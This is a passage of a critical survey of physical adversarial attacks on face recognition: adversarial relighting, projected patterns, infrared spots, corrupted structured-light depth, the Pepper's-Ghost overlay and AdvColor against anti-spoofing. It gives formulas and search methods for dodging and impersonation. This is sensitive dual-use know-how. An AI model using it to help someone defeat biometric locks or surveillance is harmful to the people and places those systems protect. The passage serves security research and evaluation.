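When the cap *ε* is small, neither random light nor the light that AQ-ARA finds does much harm. The difference becomes clear at *ε* = 0.4, where FaceNet, tested on CelebA, ranks a pair of strangers above a genuine pair 0.7 per cent of the time in random light but 10.5 per cent of the time in AQ-ARA's light. At *ε* = 0.8, the figures are 4.9 and 27.6 per cent. A test with only random lights would have suggested that FaceNet copes well with changes of up to 0.4, although much worse lights exist within that limit.

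The comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage, because a random change averages only half the cap, while AQ-ARA can move every coefficient by the full cap. A fairer comparison is AQ-ARA at *ε* = 0.4 against random light at *ε* = 0.8, where the average random change is also 0.4. AQ-ARA then causes about twice as many ranking errors on both collections, so the choice of direction still matters, but less than the rows of the table suggest. Zhang and colleagues also drew only one random light per picture. An attacker who tried a hundred and kept the most harmful one would do better than this baseline.

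Zhang and colleagues also describe the baseline in two different ways, once as relighting by division and once as relighting with DPR's network. If they used DPR, the random pictures and the AQ-ARA pictures differ in rendering method as well as lighting, and ghost edges from the division could explain part of the gap. This probably doesn't matter at *ε* = 0.1, where AQ-ARA's pictures lower the AUC by only 0.0019, but flaws from division grow as the new light differs more from the original.

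AP-ARA lowered FaceNet's AUC less than the strongest searches did. On CelebA, the static and dynamic forms both lowered it to 0.963. On VGGFace2, the dynamic form lowered it to 0.916 and the static form to 0.932. All these results lie between those of AQ-ARA at *ε* = 0.2 and *ε* = 0.4.

### From AUC to missed matches

None of these figures is an error rate at a threshold someone might use in practice. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would accept half of all strangers, but border gates and phones allow very few false matches.

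AUC is an average, so two systems with the same AUC can miss very different shares of genuine pairs at a strict threshold. In one hypothetical system, 95 per cent of genuine pairs score above every pair of strangers, and the other 5 per cent score below every pair of strangers. Its AUC is 0.95, and at a strict threshold it misses 5 per cent of genuine pairs. In a second, every genuine pair scores above 95 per cent of stranger pairs but below the remaining 5 per cent. Its AUC is also 0.95, but it misses every genuine pair at any threshold that keeps false matches below 5 per cent.

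AUC does set a minimum for the share of genuine pairs missed at a strict threshold. If the threshold rejects practically all stranger pairs, each genuine pair above it outscores practically all stranger pairs, so the share of genuine pairs above the threshold can't be larger than the AUC. With an AUC of 0.7245, FaceNet must miss at least 27.5 per cent of the genuine pairs and might miss far more. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 5 per cent for random light at *ε* = 0.8, and 0.35 per cent for the untouched CelebA pictures.

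This minimum applies only if the threshold also rejects nearly all strangers among the relit pictures. An operator sets the threshold on ordinary photographs, but harsh light could raise the network's similarity scores for different people as well as lower them for the same person. AUC combines the two effects. To separate them, a tester would have to set the threshold on ordinary photographs, then report false matches and missed matches for the relit ones.

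### Transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues also gave the pictures they had made with FaceNet to two other networks, ArcFace and CosFace. The table shows the AUCs.

| Pictures and network | No relighting | Random, *ε* = 0.4 | Random, *ε* = 0.8 | AQ-ARA, *ε* = 0.4 | AQ-ARA, *ε* = 0.8 | AP-ARA, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, FaceNet (attacked) | 0.9965 | 0.9928 | 0.9506 | 0.8952 | 0.7245 | 0.9633 |
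| CelebA, ArcFace | 0.9459 | 0.9258 | 0.8769 | 0.8394 | 0.7300 | 0.8527 |
| CelebA, CosFace | 0.9613 | 0.9424 | 0.8842 | 0.8486 | 0.7328 | 0.8668 |
| VGGFace2, FaceNet (attacked) | 0.9736 | 0.9634 | 0.9116 | 0.8339 | 0.6789 | 0.9156 |
| VGGFace2, ArcFace | 0.8664 | 0.9455 (apparent misprint) | 0.7890 | 0.7415 | 0.6551 | 0.7454 |
| VGGFace2, CosFace | 0.9022 | 0.8783 | 0.8130 | 0.7656 | 0.6610 | 0.7759 |

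The value of 0.9455 for ArcFace on VGGFace2 is almost certainly wrong. It would mean that random relighting made ArcFace perform much better than on the untouched pictures, and the neighbouring values in the series are only 0.8604 at *ε* = 0.2 and 0.7890 at *ε* = 0.8. A one-digit typo would explain it, since 0.8455 fits the series well.

The attack clearly transfers between networks. At *ε* = 0.8 on CelebA, AQ-ARA lowers the AUC by 0.27 for FaceNet, 0.22 for ArcFace and 0.23 for CosFace. Colour attacks, by contrast, often lost half or more of their success on a network that the attacker had not used. One likely reason for the difference is that relighting changes only nine lighting coefficients. These produce broad patterns of light and dark, which affect other networks too, and give the attacker little ability to exploit weaknesses specific to one network.

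At smaller caps, the attack did more harm to the networks it had not used. At *ε* = 0.2 on CelebA, the AUC fell by 0.012 for FaceNet but by about 0.03 for the other two. This probably has more to do with the networks than with the attack, because random light also hurt ArcFace and CosFace more than FaceNet. Both also did worse on the untouched pictures. ArcFace's AUC of 0.8664 on VGGFace2 means that, before any attack, it rated two strangers as more alike than a genuine pair 13 per cent of the time, which is surprisingly poor for the newest of the three methods. The trained copies may have been weak, or the software's face cropping may not have suited them, so a well-tuned system might resist the attack better.

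AP-ARA transfers surprisingly well given how little it harms FaceNet. On ArcFace and CosFace, the dynamic form comes close to AQ-ARA at *ε* = 0.4. This might be because AP-ARA redraws the face, which can remove fine detail that ArcFace relies on. The random-light results partly test this explanation, but only if Zhang and colleagues used DPR to produce them. In that case, redrawing does little harm by itself, because ArcFace's AUC fell only from 0.9459 to 0.9444 on CelebA at *ε* = 0.1. If they used division instead, testing the explanation would require running AP-ARA's networks with the light left unchanged.

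FaceNet dates from 2015, CosFace from 2018 and ArcFace from 2019. The abstract of the paper's 2024 journal version describes the attack as tested on "several" models. The commercial systems at the top of NIST's tables are far more accurate than the networks in the table above, but NIST doesn't search for the worst light, so its results don't show how well those systems would resist the attack.

### Whether the relit faces look natural

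Zhang and colleagues call their pictures realistic. They support this with examples and two automatic scores, BRISQUE and NIQE, which measure a picture's quality without comparing it with the original. Higher scores mean a less natural picture.

| Light, CelebA pictures | FaceNet's AUC | BRISQUE | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relighting | 0.9965 | 33.48 | 4.23 |
| Random, *ε* = 0.8 | 0.9506 | 38.10 | 4.92 |
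| AQ-ARA, *ε* = 0.2 | 0.9841 | 34.38 | 4.27 |
| AQ-ARA, *ε* = 0.4 | 0.8952 | 39.87 | 4.83 |
| AQ-ARA, *ε* = 0.8 | 0.7245 | 44.68 | 5.70 |
| AP-ARA, dynamic | 0.9633 | 36.88 | 4.35 |

The strongest attacks have the worst naturalness scores, much as the most successful colour attacks in SCOOTER tended to look worst to people. The headline AUC of 0.7245 comes from the least natural pictures in the table. At *ε* = 0.2, the scores hardly differ from those of the untouched photographs, but the attack has little effect.

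It is hard to tell from a score how a picture looks to a viewer. The untouched photographs in VGGFace2 have a BRISQUE score of 41.70, which is worse than the CelebA pictures' score after AQ-ARA at *ε* = 0.4. The difference between the two original collections is therefore larger than the effect of a fairly strong attack. AQ-ARA at *ε* = 0.1 slightly improved the scores on both collections. Neither score was designed to detect light that falls on a face from an unlikely direction, and Zhang and colleagues report no study in which people judged the pictures.

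### Which directions of light do the most harm

To see where AQ-ARA changes the light, Zhang and colleagues drew the old and new lights as shading on a plain sphere and marked the point where the two spheres differed most. They did this for many pictures and counted the marks in each area. At *ε* = 0.1 and 0.2, most marks fell in four places around the centre. At larger values of *ε*, they spread out, with more of them in the lower part of the sphere.

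Zhang and colleagues conclude that face recognition is especially sensitive to light from these directions. This is plausible for light from below. The sun, the sky and most lamps are above people's heads, so training photographs probably contain few faces lit mainly from underneath. But the marks show only the size of the change, not whether the light became stronger or weaker, so some may represent light from below that AQ-ARA reduced.

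The four places may partly be a by-product of the search. Each step moves the left-right and up-down coefficients by the same amount. If each keeps moving in one direction, the combined change is greatest on a diagonal, such as upper left or lower right. There are four such diagonals on the visible side of the sphere, whatever the network is sensitive to. Zhang and colleagues noticed that AQ-ARA tends to produce clearly directional light, and one of their two examples runs diagonally. A direct test would relight each face with a single lamp of fixed brightness from many positions and measure the similarity at each one.

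### Phy-ARA: from the computed light to a real lamp

Phy-ARA starts with a photograph of a volunteer, taken with a fixed camera in natural light. The experimenters run AQ-ARA on the photograph to find an adversarial light. A robot arm then moves a lamp to reproduce that light, while software estimates the current light from the camera picture and compares it with the target, until the two are as close as possible. The method for steering the lamp comes from research on detecting fine changes in objects, where photographs taken at different times need the same lighting.

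Zhang and colleagues tested this on one volunteer. The scores below are FaceNet's similarity to another photograph of the same person.

| Picture | Similarity | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7099 | |
| AQ-ARA, computed | 0.3107 | 0.3992 |
| Phy-ARA, real lamp | 0.5896 | 0.1203 |

The real lamp achieved only about 30 per cent of the computed drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a real lamp can reproduce the light, because the two relit pictures look very similar. But FaceNet gave the two pictures very different scores, which counts against that conclusion.

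The shortfall may arise partly because a single lamp has a position and a brightness, while the computed light has nine coefficients that can vary separately, so an exact match is usually impossible. AQ-ARA's lights tend to have a main direction, but AP-ARA's are more complex and would probably be even harder to imitate with one lamp. The division may also leave small flaws in the computed picture that help lower the score and that no lamp can reproduce.

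Cast shadows are another difference, since the shading formula cannot produce them. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Relighting with Realistic Shadows*, note that most relighting methods leave out such hard shadows. DPR can produce only soft ones because it was trained mainly on pictures taken in diffuse light. Zhou and colleagues had tested it in similar light, averaging three or four photographs taken under different lamps to imitate the soft light of everyday pictures.

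The missing shadows could make the attack look stronger or weaker than it is. A light that works in simulation may fail in a room because real shadows change the image. But a hard shadow across the eyes or mouth might disrupt face recognition more than any smooth shading could, and AQ-ARA can't search for one. Hou and colleagues handle such shadows by tracing a line from each point on the face towards the lamp and checking whether another part of the face blocks it. They train a network with extra emphasis on the shadow edges. A relighting attack built on such a method would show how much the smooth model leaves out.

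It is also unclear whether the real lamp hid the volunteer's identity, because Zhang and colleagues give no threshold for a match. At a threshold of 0.65, the system would have matched the original picture and rejected the one under the lamp, but at 0.5 it would have accepted both. They report that random relighting lowered the similarity only slightly, but one volunteer and one computed light cannot show how often the method works or how much the score would vary between two photographs in the same light. A convincing test would need many people, several photographs of each, and the same lamp in randomly chosen positions for comparison.

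The set-up is unlikely to help someone evade a camera in public. The volunteer had to stay in front of a fixed camera while a robot arm adjusted the lamp, and the operator of a real checkpoint would notice the arm and controls the lighting. Zhang and colleagues also expect the attack to work less well when the face is very low in resolution or largely covered.

### Later work

No independent test of ARA on newer face recognition models seems to have appeared. In their 2026 survey of ways to hide identity, Wei and colleagues still use ARA as their example of adversarial lighting against ordinary two-dimensional face recognition. They mention its "physical-world verification", which involved a single volunteer. Their other example targets systems that measure the three-dimensional shape of a face by projecting patterns of light onto it.

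Researchers have applied adversarial relighting to software other than face recognition. Zhang and colleagues had suggested using it to probe tasks such as detecting deepfakes, estimating age and measuring heart rhythm from video. *Lighting is Unreliable* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) attacks software that estimates a person's heart rate from a video of their face. The team is largely different, but Qing Guo is an author of both papers.

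## Light projected onto a live face

A projector can light each small patch of skin differently, whereas a lamp lights a face in broad gradients. An attacker can therefore project a pattern much closer to pixel noise onto a live face. This makes impersonation more feasible, because the pattern has thousands of adjustable values, compared with nine in the relighting attacks. However, the projector, skin, room light and camera can all alter the pattern before it reaches the software, and the attack has to keep working while the head moves.

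### What happens to the pattern on the way

With a projector in the room, the formula for a matte face needs a second light, P:

I = R × (f(N, L) + f(N, P))

A pattern computed for a flat picture comes out uneven when projected onto a real face, because parts of the face differ in reflectance and in their angle to the projector. Suppose a patch of cheek has a reflectance of 0.6 and receives 1 unit of room light, so its pixel value is 0.60. If the projector adds 0.2 units, the value rises to 0.72. The value for an eyebrow with a reflectance of 0.1 rises only from 0.10 to 0.12, a sixth as much. Skin turned away from the projector also gets less of the extra light.

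Room light reduces the projected pattern's contrast. If the room is four times as bright, the same cheek's brightness rises from 2.40 to 2.52, an increase of 5 per cent instead of 20. The camera also shortens its exposure in the brighter room, which further reduces the change in the stored picture.

A projector also can't remove light, so it can't directly reproduce pixel noise, which darkens some pixels and brightens others. An attacker can work around this by lighting the whole scene grey and projecting less light wherever the picture should be darker. *VIPA* (2026), an attack on image classifiers, starts its search from a plain grey pattern like this.

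Neither the projector nor the camera reproduces colours exactly. An attacker can measure the combined error and alter the pattern to cancel it, but only within the range of colours the projector can produce.

### Optimising over random transformations

A pattern computed for a single photograph may work only when the face is exactly where it was in that photograph. The usual remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to simulate many small changes and look for a pattern that works well on average across them. For impersonation, the attacker solves

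minimise Σᵢ *wᵢ* · D(*e*(*Tᵢ*(*x*) + *δ*), *e*(*y*)) over *δ*, with a cap on the size of *δ*

Here *x* is the attacker's photograph, *y* is the target's, and *e* is the face recognition network. Each *Tᵢ* is a change such as a shift, a rotation or a resizing, and *wᵢ* is its weight. D is the distance between two embeddings. The pattern *δ* is the same for every *Tᵢ* because the projector doesn't adjust to head movement.

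For example, suppose the threshold for a match is 0.6. Pattern A reaches a similarity of 0.90 when perfectly aligned but 0.20 when the head moves slightly to either side. Pattern B reaches 0.65 in all three positions. A search that tested only perfect alignment would choose A. A search that averages over the three positions gives A 0.43 and B 0.65, so it chooses B, which gets a match every time.

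The method protects only against changes that the attacker simulated, and a pattern that works well on average can still fail in some positions. The search is also slow, because every round has to run the network once for each simulated change.

### Infrared and visible light, 2018 and 2019

Early attacks used simpler patterns. In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) used small infrared lights worn by the attacker to put spots on the face, because camera sensors respond to some infrared light that people can't see. They attacked FaceNet with white-box access.

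The dodging attack reportedly succeeded 100 per cent of the time. Enough infrared light stopped the software from locating landmarks such as the eyes, so the face never reached the recognition network. Because the attack blocks detection rather than matching, it would not help someone at a gate that stays shut until it has checked a face. For impersonation, the search adjusted the position, size and strength of simulated spots until the attacker's embedding was close to the target's. In tests on a large public collection of faces, it found a suitable set of spots more than 70 per cent of the time.

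The physical evidence for impersonation was much thinner. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* that the test with real lights involved one attacker and four successful targets, and that the simulated pictures did not look much like the real ones. They also mention the health risk of strong infrared light so close to the eyes. They were promoting their own attack, which shines an infrared laser into the camera instead of onto the face, but their objections are specific and easy to check.

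They also ran two newer face detectors on published pictures of another infrared device, Privacy Visor, which was meant to hide its wearer from face detection. Both detectors found the faces. The 2018 dodging result may likewise no longer hold against newer systems.

*VLA* (Shen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) splits a visible-light pattern into two frames, one that alters the face in the camera's picture and one meant to hide the alteration from people nearby. The eye blends frames that follow each other quickly, but a camera with a short exposure can capture one of them alone.

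### Fifty people and a projector

Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, ran a feasibility study with 50 people at the research arm of the payment company Visa. They wanted to compute patterns quickly enough to switch targets on the spot, so they shortened the search over random transformations. Instead of scoring every transformed picture, they averaged the pictures and scored the average:

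minimise D(*e*(*x̄* + *δ*), *e*(*y*)), where *x̄* = Σᵢ *wᵢTᵢ*(*x*)

Scoring an average of shifted and rotated faces takes one run of the network per round, however many changes the average includes. But the average is a blur that no camera will record, so the search also scored the pattern on the original photograph and combined the two distances. It added a little random brightness in each round to make the pattern more robust to small changes in light.

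Each volunteer moved their head naturally for about 30 seconds while a camera recorded the projected pattern on their face. The attempt counted as a success if any picture scored above a threshold with a false match rate of 0.01 per cent. The comparison used a different photograph of the target from the one used to compute the pattern.

| Test | FaceNet (white-box) | SphereFace (white-box) | Commercial system (black-box) |
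|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the actor Rowan Atkinson | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonating one of three other famous people | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
| Impersonating the five most similar people in a database | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | not tested |
| Dodging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

For the commercial system, Nguyen and colleagues computed the patterns on FaceNet and relied on transfer. The success rate for impersonation fell from 92 to 60 per cent, which is still high for a black-box attack. But the samples were small, and with 15 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 77 per cent. Choosing targets who already resembled the attacker gave no visible advantage.

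Counting an attempt as successful if a single picture matches makes the attack look more reliable than it was from moment to moment, but chance matches alone can't explain the result. If the camera had taken 300 unrelated pictures in 30 seconds, a stranger would have passed in about 3 per cent of attempts. The real figure would be lower because consecutive pictures of the same person are very alike. However, bright projected light might itself raise the scores between strangers, and the study includes no test with a random pattern to check this. At the threshold used, strangers would also be accepted about a hundred times as often as the one-in-a-million rate that Apple gives for Face ID.

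The one-picture rule is realistic for impersonation, since many systems keep taking pictures until they find a match. For dodging, it would make sense to require the attack to work in every picture, because a surveillance camera needs only one good picture to identify someone. Nguyen and colleagues do not state a separate rule for dodging, so the 7 successes in 10 are hard to interpret.

Attacks failed because room light overpowered the projector, the pattern was poorly focused, the head was in an extreme position, or the pattern covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected one. All the tests used fixed lighting, and none included anti-spoofing checks. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that checks designed for prints and masks would not work under changing light, but left this for later work.

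### Building the equipment's limits into the search

A pattern found without considering the projector may depend on fine detail or colours that the projector can't reproduce, and correcting the pattern afterwards can't restore them. In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore took the equipment's resolution and colours into account during the search for a pattern.

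The tests used five living people and five dummy heads or masks against three face recognition models, under fixed office light. Similarity scores were on average only 14 per cent lower with the real projector than in the digital version of the attack. Phy-ARA's lamp produced less than a third of the computed effect, but that test had only one volunteer.

Jiang and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100 per cent, but they made success easier by counting the best of three photographs and by using the thresholds that gave each model its highest accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of face photographs. Those thresholds weight false matches and missed matches equally, whereas a phone or a border gate has to be far stricter about false matches. For commercial systems, they give average confidence scores, which don't show how many attempts would have got through.

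Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, went further and modelled the light's whole path to the stored picture. The attack computes a texture for a three-dimensional model of the face, so that the pattern follows the nose and cheeks, and then predicts the colour that each projected point will have on skin. According to the supplement to the paper, the prediction combines four curves, which a simplified formula can express as a sum over wavelengths λ:

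colour = Σ_λ (projector light(λ) + daylight(λ)) × skin reflectance(λ) × observer sensitivity(λ)

The calculation has to work wavelength by wavelength because two lights can look the same on a white wall but different on skin. The supplement uses a single reflectance curve, for Asian skin. Skin reflectance varies between people, so the prediction would be less accurate for many faces, and the supplement includes no test of how much this matters.

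A neural network then imitates the processing inside the camera. It has six adjustable settings: brightness and contrast, hue and saturation, gamma, colour correction and two kinds of noise removal. Liu and colleagues trained it on 2,270 pairs of pictures from a camera simulator. Unlike the simulator, the network provides gradients, which the search uses to calculate how a change in the pattern will affect the final picture.

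The supplement reports that 50 physical tests confirmed misalignment was a negligible problem, but it doesn't report how many matches they produced. In a user study, 30 people compared the attack with a printed patch and a 3D-printed mask, and chose the best for stealth, practicality and appearance. Like the sharing study of AdvCF, this can only rank the attacks, so a projected face could be less conspicuous than a plastic mask and still be easy to notice.

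Wei and colleagues write in their survey that methods such as ProjAttacker close the gap between digital and physical attacks. Hui Wei also co-wrote the ProjAttacker paper, so this is not an independent judgement.

In research on other image classifiers, a pattern computed for one camera position may fail when the camera moves, and one computed for one classifier may fail on another. Two projector attacks are designed to address both problems, but neither targets face recognition. *CAPAA* (2025) combines the gradients of several classifiers and allows for changes in the camera's position. *VIPA* (November 2026) describes itself as the first projector attack that is independent of both viewpoint and classifier.

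### How projected stripes measure depth

Some face recognition systems measure the shape of the face as well as its appearance, so a flat photograph does not fool them. One common method, structured light, projects a known pattern onto the face and films it from a slightly different position. A straight stripe looks bent to the camera because each part of it shifts sideways by an amount that depends on how far away the skin is. If the system can identify which part of the pattern fell on a given point, it can locate that point where a line from the projector meets a line from the camera.

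To identify each part of the pattern, many scanners project stripes whose brightness rises and falls in a smooth wave. They take *N* pictures and move the wave along by the same fraction of a stripe each time. At a given point, picture *n* has the brightness

*Iₙ* = A + B cos(φ − 2π*n*/*N*)

A is the steady part of the light, B is the strength of the stripes as reflected by the skin, and φ is the phase, the point's position within the wave. The scanner recovers the phase from

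tan φ = Σ *Iₙ* sin(2π*n*/*N*) / Σ *Iₙ* cos(2π*n*/*N*)

With four pictures, this reduces to tan φ = (*I*₁ − *I*₃) / (*I*₀ − *I*₂). If the readings are 125, 143.3, 75 and 56.7, the ratio is 86.6 / 50 = 1.73, so the phase is 60 degrees. Subtracting the readings removes A and dividing removes B, so steady room light and skin tone don't affect the result. The phase repeats with every stripe, so the scanner needs extra coded pictures to identify which stripe it is measuring.

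Suppose an attacker adds 20 to the second reading only. The ratio becomes 106.6 / 50 = 2.13, and the phase becomes about 65 degrees. The scanner matches the point to the wrong part of the pattern and calculates a false depth. Adding 20 to all four readings would not change the phase, because the subtraction cancels the increase.

### Corrupting the depth

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, developed two attacks on this process. The phase shifting attack alters the scanner's own stripes so that they encode false depths. It requires control of the projector inside the scanner, which Li and colleagues acknowledge an attacker usually doesn't have. The phase superposition attack adds light from a second projector. It targets scanners that take a single picture and use a neural network to estimate the phase, perhaps because a constant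 extra pattern would cancel out in a scanner that takes several.

The scanner turns the phase into a point cloud, which the network assigns to a person. Both attacks search for depth changes that make the network misidentify the face, then work out which stripes would produce them. The search penalises large changes, especially in the middle of the face and in flat areas, where people would notice them most. The phase shifting attack may move the phase by at most one stripe, because a bigger shift could make the scanner match the wrong stripe.

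Li and colleagues also extended the search over random transformations to three dimensions, turning and shifting the simulated head in each round. This and two other improvements raised the impersonation success rate by 20 to 34 percentage points, depending on the network.

In simulation, the phase shifting attack succeeded in 95 per cent of dodging attempts and 47 per cent of impersonation attempts, averaged over five networks. Each network chooses one name from a fixed list. Dodging succeeded more often largely because any wrong name counted, so the search could move the face towards whichever other person was easiest to reach. For impersonation, the researchers picked the target name at random, and that person's face might have had a very different shape. Impersonation success ranged from 26 to 62 per cent across the networks, while dodging stayed above 90 per cent on all of them.

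The attack was only slightly better at impersonation than the best of four older methods, which succeeded about 44 per cent of the time on average. Its clearer advantage was that it usually distorted the measured face less. It works well only with white-box access. When Li and colleagues tested the dodging attack on a network it had not been computed for, it succeeded 17 to 54 per cent of the time.

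In tests with real projectors and ten people, both attacks succeeded 90 per cent of the time at dodging and 40 per cent at impersonation. These rates are close to the simulated ones, but if each person made one attempt, a single different outcome would change a rate by 10 points. Li and colleagues built the scanner themselves and did not attack a commercial product, though they name the iPhone as a device that uses structured light and expect the method to extend to infrared scanners. A phone also uses a threshold instead of choosing from a list, so the dodging rate in particular does not apply to it.

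### The Ghost Attack

Pepper's Ghost is a theatrical trick from the 19th century. A sheet of glass reflects a brightly lit actor whom the audience can't see directly, so that a transparent figure seems to stand on the stage. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, published in October 2026, used the same trick to lay one person's face over another's in front of a camera. The light mixes in the air, before it reaches the lens:

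I = (1 − ρ) × I_attacker + ρ × I_target

Here ρ is the share of light that the glass reflects. The attack needs a picture of the target but no access to the software, and it doesn't compute a pattern. The attacker can adjust only the strength and position of the reflection.

The result resembles a morph, a blend of two people's faces that criminals may submit as a passport photograph so that both can use the passport. Fitzsimmons and Czajka therefore tested face matchers, anti-spoofing detectors and morphing detectors. Their dataset has a video for each of 100 identities, in which the reflection varies from absent to full strength.

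The researchers used a photograph on a laptop screen instead of a living attacker to make the tests easier to reproduce. This undermines the anti-spoofing result. Anti-spoofing programs are supposed to reject photographs of a screen, but the three tested accepted 90 to 95 per cent of them as live even without the reflection. With the reflection at full strength, they accepted between 80 and 95 per cent. The reflection made two of the programs more likely to reject the pictures and had almost no effect on the third. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that tests with living people would lead to the same conclusions, but tests on programs that already accept a screen can't show whether the attack defeats a working check.

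The matchers' results depend heavily on whose identity counts as a match. The table shows the share of all sampled frames, at every strength of reflection, that each matcher accepted as the projected person or as a third person who was in neither picture.

| Face matcher | Projected person, 5% false match rate | Third person, 5% | Projected person, 1% false match rate | Third person, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
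| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

The headline figure for ArcFace is 32.75 per cent, but most of those frames matched a third person, which doesn't help an attacker unlock one particular phone. Such matches are also unsurprising at a false match rate of 5 per cent, where an ordinary photograph compared with 98 strangers would match about five of them. Even a false match rate of 1 per cent is ten thousand times the rate Apple gives for Face ID.

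Because the table includes weak reflections, the rates at full strength may be higher. The attack also looks stronger when whole videos are counted. At the 1 per cent threshold, buffalo_l accepted at least one frame as the projected person in 27 of the 100 videos. This is probably the most worrying result for a system that keeps trying until it finds a match, since buffalo_l is a fairly modern model. Buffalo_l did not accept any frames as a third person.

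The four morphing detectors, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka had trained themselves, missed between 16 and 61 per cent of the attacked frames when set to reject 3 per cent of genuine pictures. Two of them missed more of the reflections than of ordinary digital morphs, and the other two missed fewer. The reflections also made poor morphs, because a shared passport photograph has to match both people and at most 0.4 per cent of frames did.

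Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe the attack as breaking all three parts of a system at once. Their tables list a separate rate for each part, but not the share of frames that got past all three, which is what an attacker would care about.

### Where an attacker could use this

The person in front of the camera is normally the attacker and so, in principle, willing to cooperate. The volunteers faced the camera and stayed within reach of the light, as someone trying to unlock a device would. Someone walking past a surveillance camera would not stay in position, so the projector would have to follow their face. Infrared lights worn on the body don't need to track the face, but they produce only a few simple spots.

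Controlled lighting is a more serious limitation. Nguyen et al. and Jiang et al. worked under fixed room lighting, and Li et al. used a laboratory scanner. Wei et al. note that the field still lacks standard tests with video, varied room light and anti-spoofing, and studies of what happens when an operator changes the system or its threshold. The Ghost Attack needs a carefully balanced reflection, and its tests used perfectly still photographs.

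Researchers disagree about how practical projector attacks are. Liu and colleagues say that a small portable projector is enough and that ProjAttacker is suitable for attacking door locks, phones and attendance systems. *Adversarial Camouflage*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the 2020 one of the same title, criticises ProjAttacker for relying on dedicated equipment and controlled lighting. Wang and colleagues call projected patterns easy to notice. Both views may be right, depending on the setting. A guard at a border gate would see a coloured pattern on a traveller's face, or a sheet of glass held up to the camera, but an office door may be unguarded at night.

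The most important missing test is against anti-spoofing checks, because an unattended door has no guard to notice the attack. Liu and colleagues argue that light should pass such checks more easily than a mask because it leaves the face uncovered. That is plausible for software that looks for mask edges or covered skin. A depth camera would also still measure a real face under the pattern, so it should not reject the attacker as flat. But if the system compares that face's shape with the shape of the person being impersonated, the two will not match when the pattern fools only the colour camera.

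## Coloured light on a printed photograph

The simplest way to impersonate someone is to hold their photograph up to the camera. *Face anti-spoofing based on color texture analysis* (2015) cites an early test of this attack with pictures from social networks. On average only 39 per cent of the pictures worked, but they fooled the login software of 77 per cent of the 74 users. Anti-spoofing checks exist largely to stop such attacks.

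In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao and colleagues present AdvColor, an attack that gets printed photographs past an anti-spoofing check by changing the colour of the light that falls on them. The print already shows the right person, so the attacker needs to fool only the anti-spoofing check and wants the matcher to keep recognising the face. A dodging attack, by contrast, has to move the face's embedding.

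By contrast, many other attacks do well against a matcher tested on its own, but the anti-spoofing model in a complete system catches a substantial number of them, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025).

### A filter with three numbers

AdvColor turns the photograph grey and then scales the three colour channels. If *g* is the grey level of a pixel, from 0 to 1, its new colour is

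(R′, G′, B′) = (*c*_R · *g*, *c*_G · *g*, *c*_B · *g*)

The same three multipliers apply to every pixel. With a stated range for each, they form a very small explicit colour filter space. It has three parameters, while AdvCF has 192 and the colour film attack has four. Of the colour attacks described so far, only the hue shift has fewer than three.

The formula also describes a real print quite well. A matte grey surface reflects about the same fraction of red, green and blue light, so under coloured light each channel is that fraction times the light's strength in that channel. Coloured ink and skin are harder to predict, because they reflect some wavelengths much more than others. A flat sheet also lacks the curves of a face, parts of which turn away from the lamp. A computed colour should therefore be easier to reproduce on paper than a computed pattern is on a face, although glossy paper,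 uneven light and the camera's white balance can spoil the match.

The scaling leaves the pattern of light and dark intact. If a cheek has a grey level of 0.6 and an eyebrow 0.2, a multiplier of 0.5 turns them into 0.3 and 0.1, and the cheek is still three times as bright. But very small multipliers lose detail. At 0.1, a channel has only about 26 of its 256 levels left, and the camera's noise can hide much of the remaining detail.

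### Why colour matters more to the check than to the match

Printers can't reproduce every skin colour, and photographing a print passes the colours through a second camera. Small colour errors can therefore reveal a print even when the face looks sharp. *Face anti-spoofing based on color texture analysis* compared colour and greyscale detectors on two standard collections of real and fake faces, and found that the colour detectors were better at detecting various kinds of fake.

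One of the colour formats in that comparison, YCbCr, shows what AdvColor does to this evidence. It stores brightness, Y, separately from two colour channels, which are proportional to B − Y and R − Y. Brightness is a weighted sum:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

After AdvColor's filter, Y is *k* · *g*, where *k* is the same weighted sum of the three multipliers. The two colour channels become proportional to

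(*c*_B − *k*) · *g* and (*c*_R − *k*) · *g*

All three channels now hold the same grey picture at different strengths. The pink of the lips is gone, and so are any blotches of slightly wrong colour from the printer. A detector that relies on colour texture has only the brightness pattern and an overall tint that may be absent from its training data. Its output can be close to arbitrary, so an attacker can search for a tint that it classifies as live.

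This explanation of the attack is plausible but unproven, because Cao and colleagues attacked a different detector from the 2015 one. It does fit how engineers train matchers to disregard changes in skin tint. That training makes colour a poor tool for dodging but helps an attacker who wants the face to still match.

### Searching with yes-or-no answers

AdvColor's search needs no gradients and no scores. The anti-spoofing model returns only its decision, live or fake.

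An attacker who sees the model's score can tell which failed colour came closer and move in that direction, but one who sees only a yes or no can't tell the failures apart. To work around this, attacks on pixels usually start from an image the model already accepts and then follow the boundary between yes and no. They need many queries to choose the direction of each step because there are tens of thousands of pixel values to adjust.

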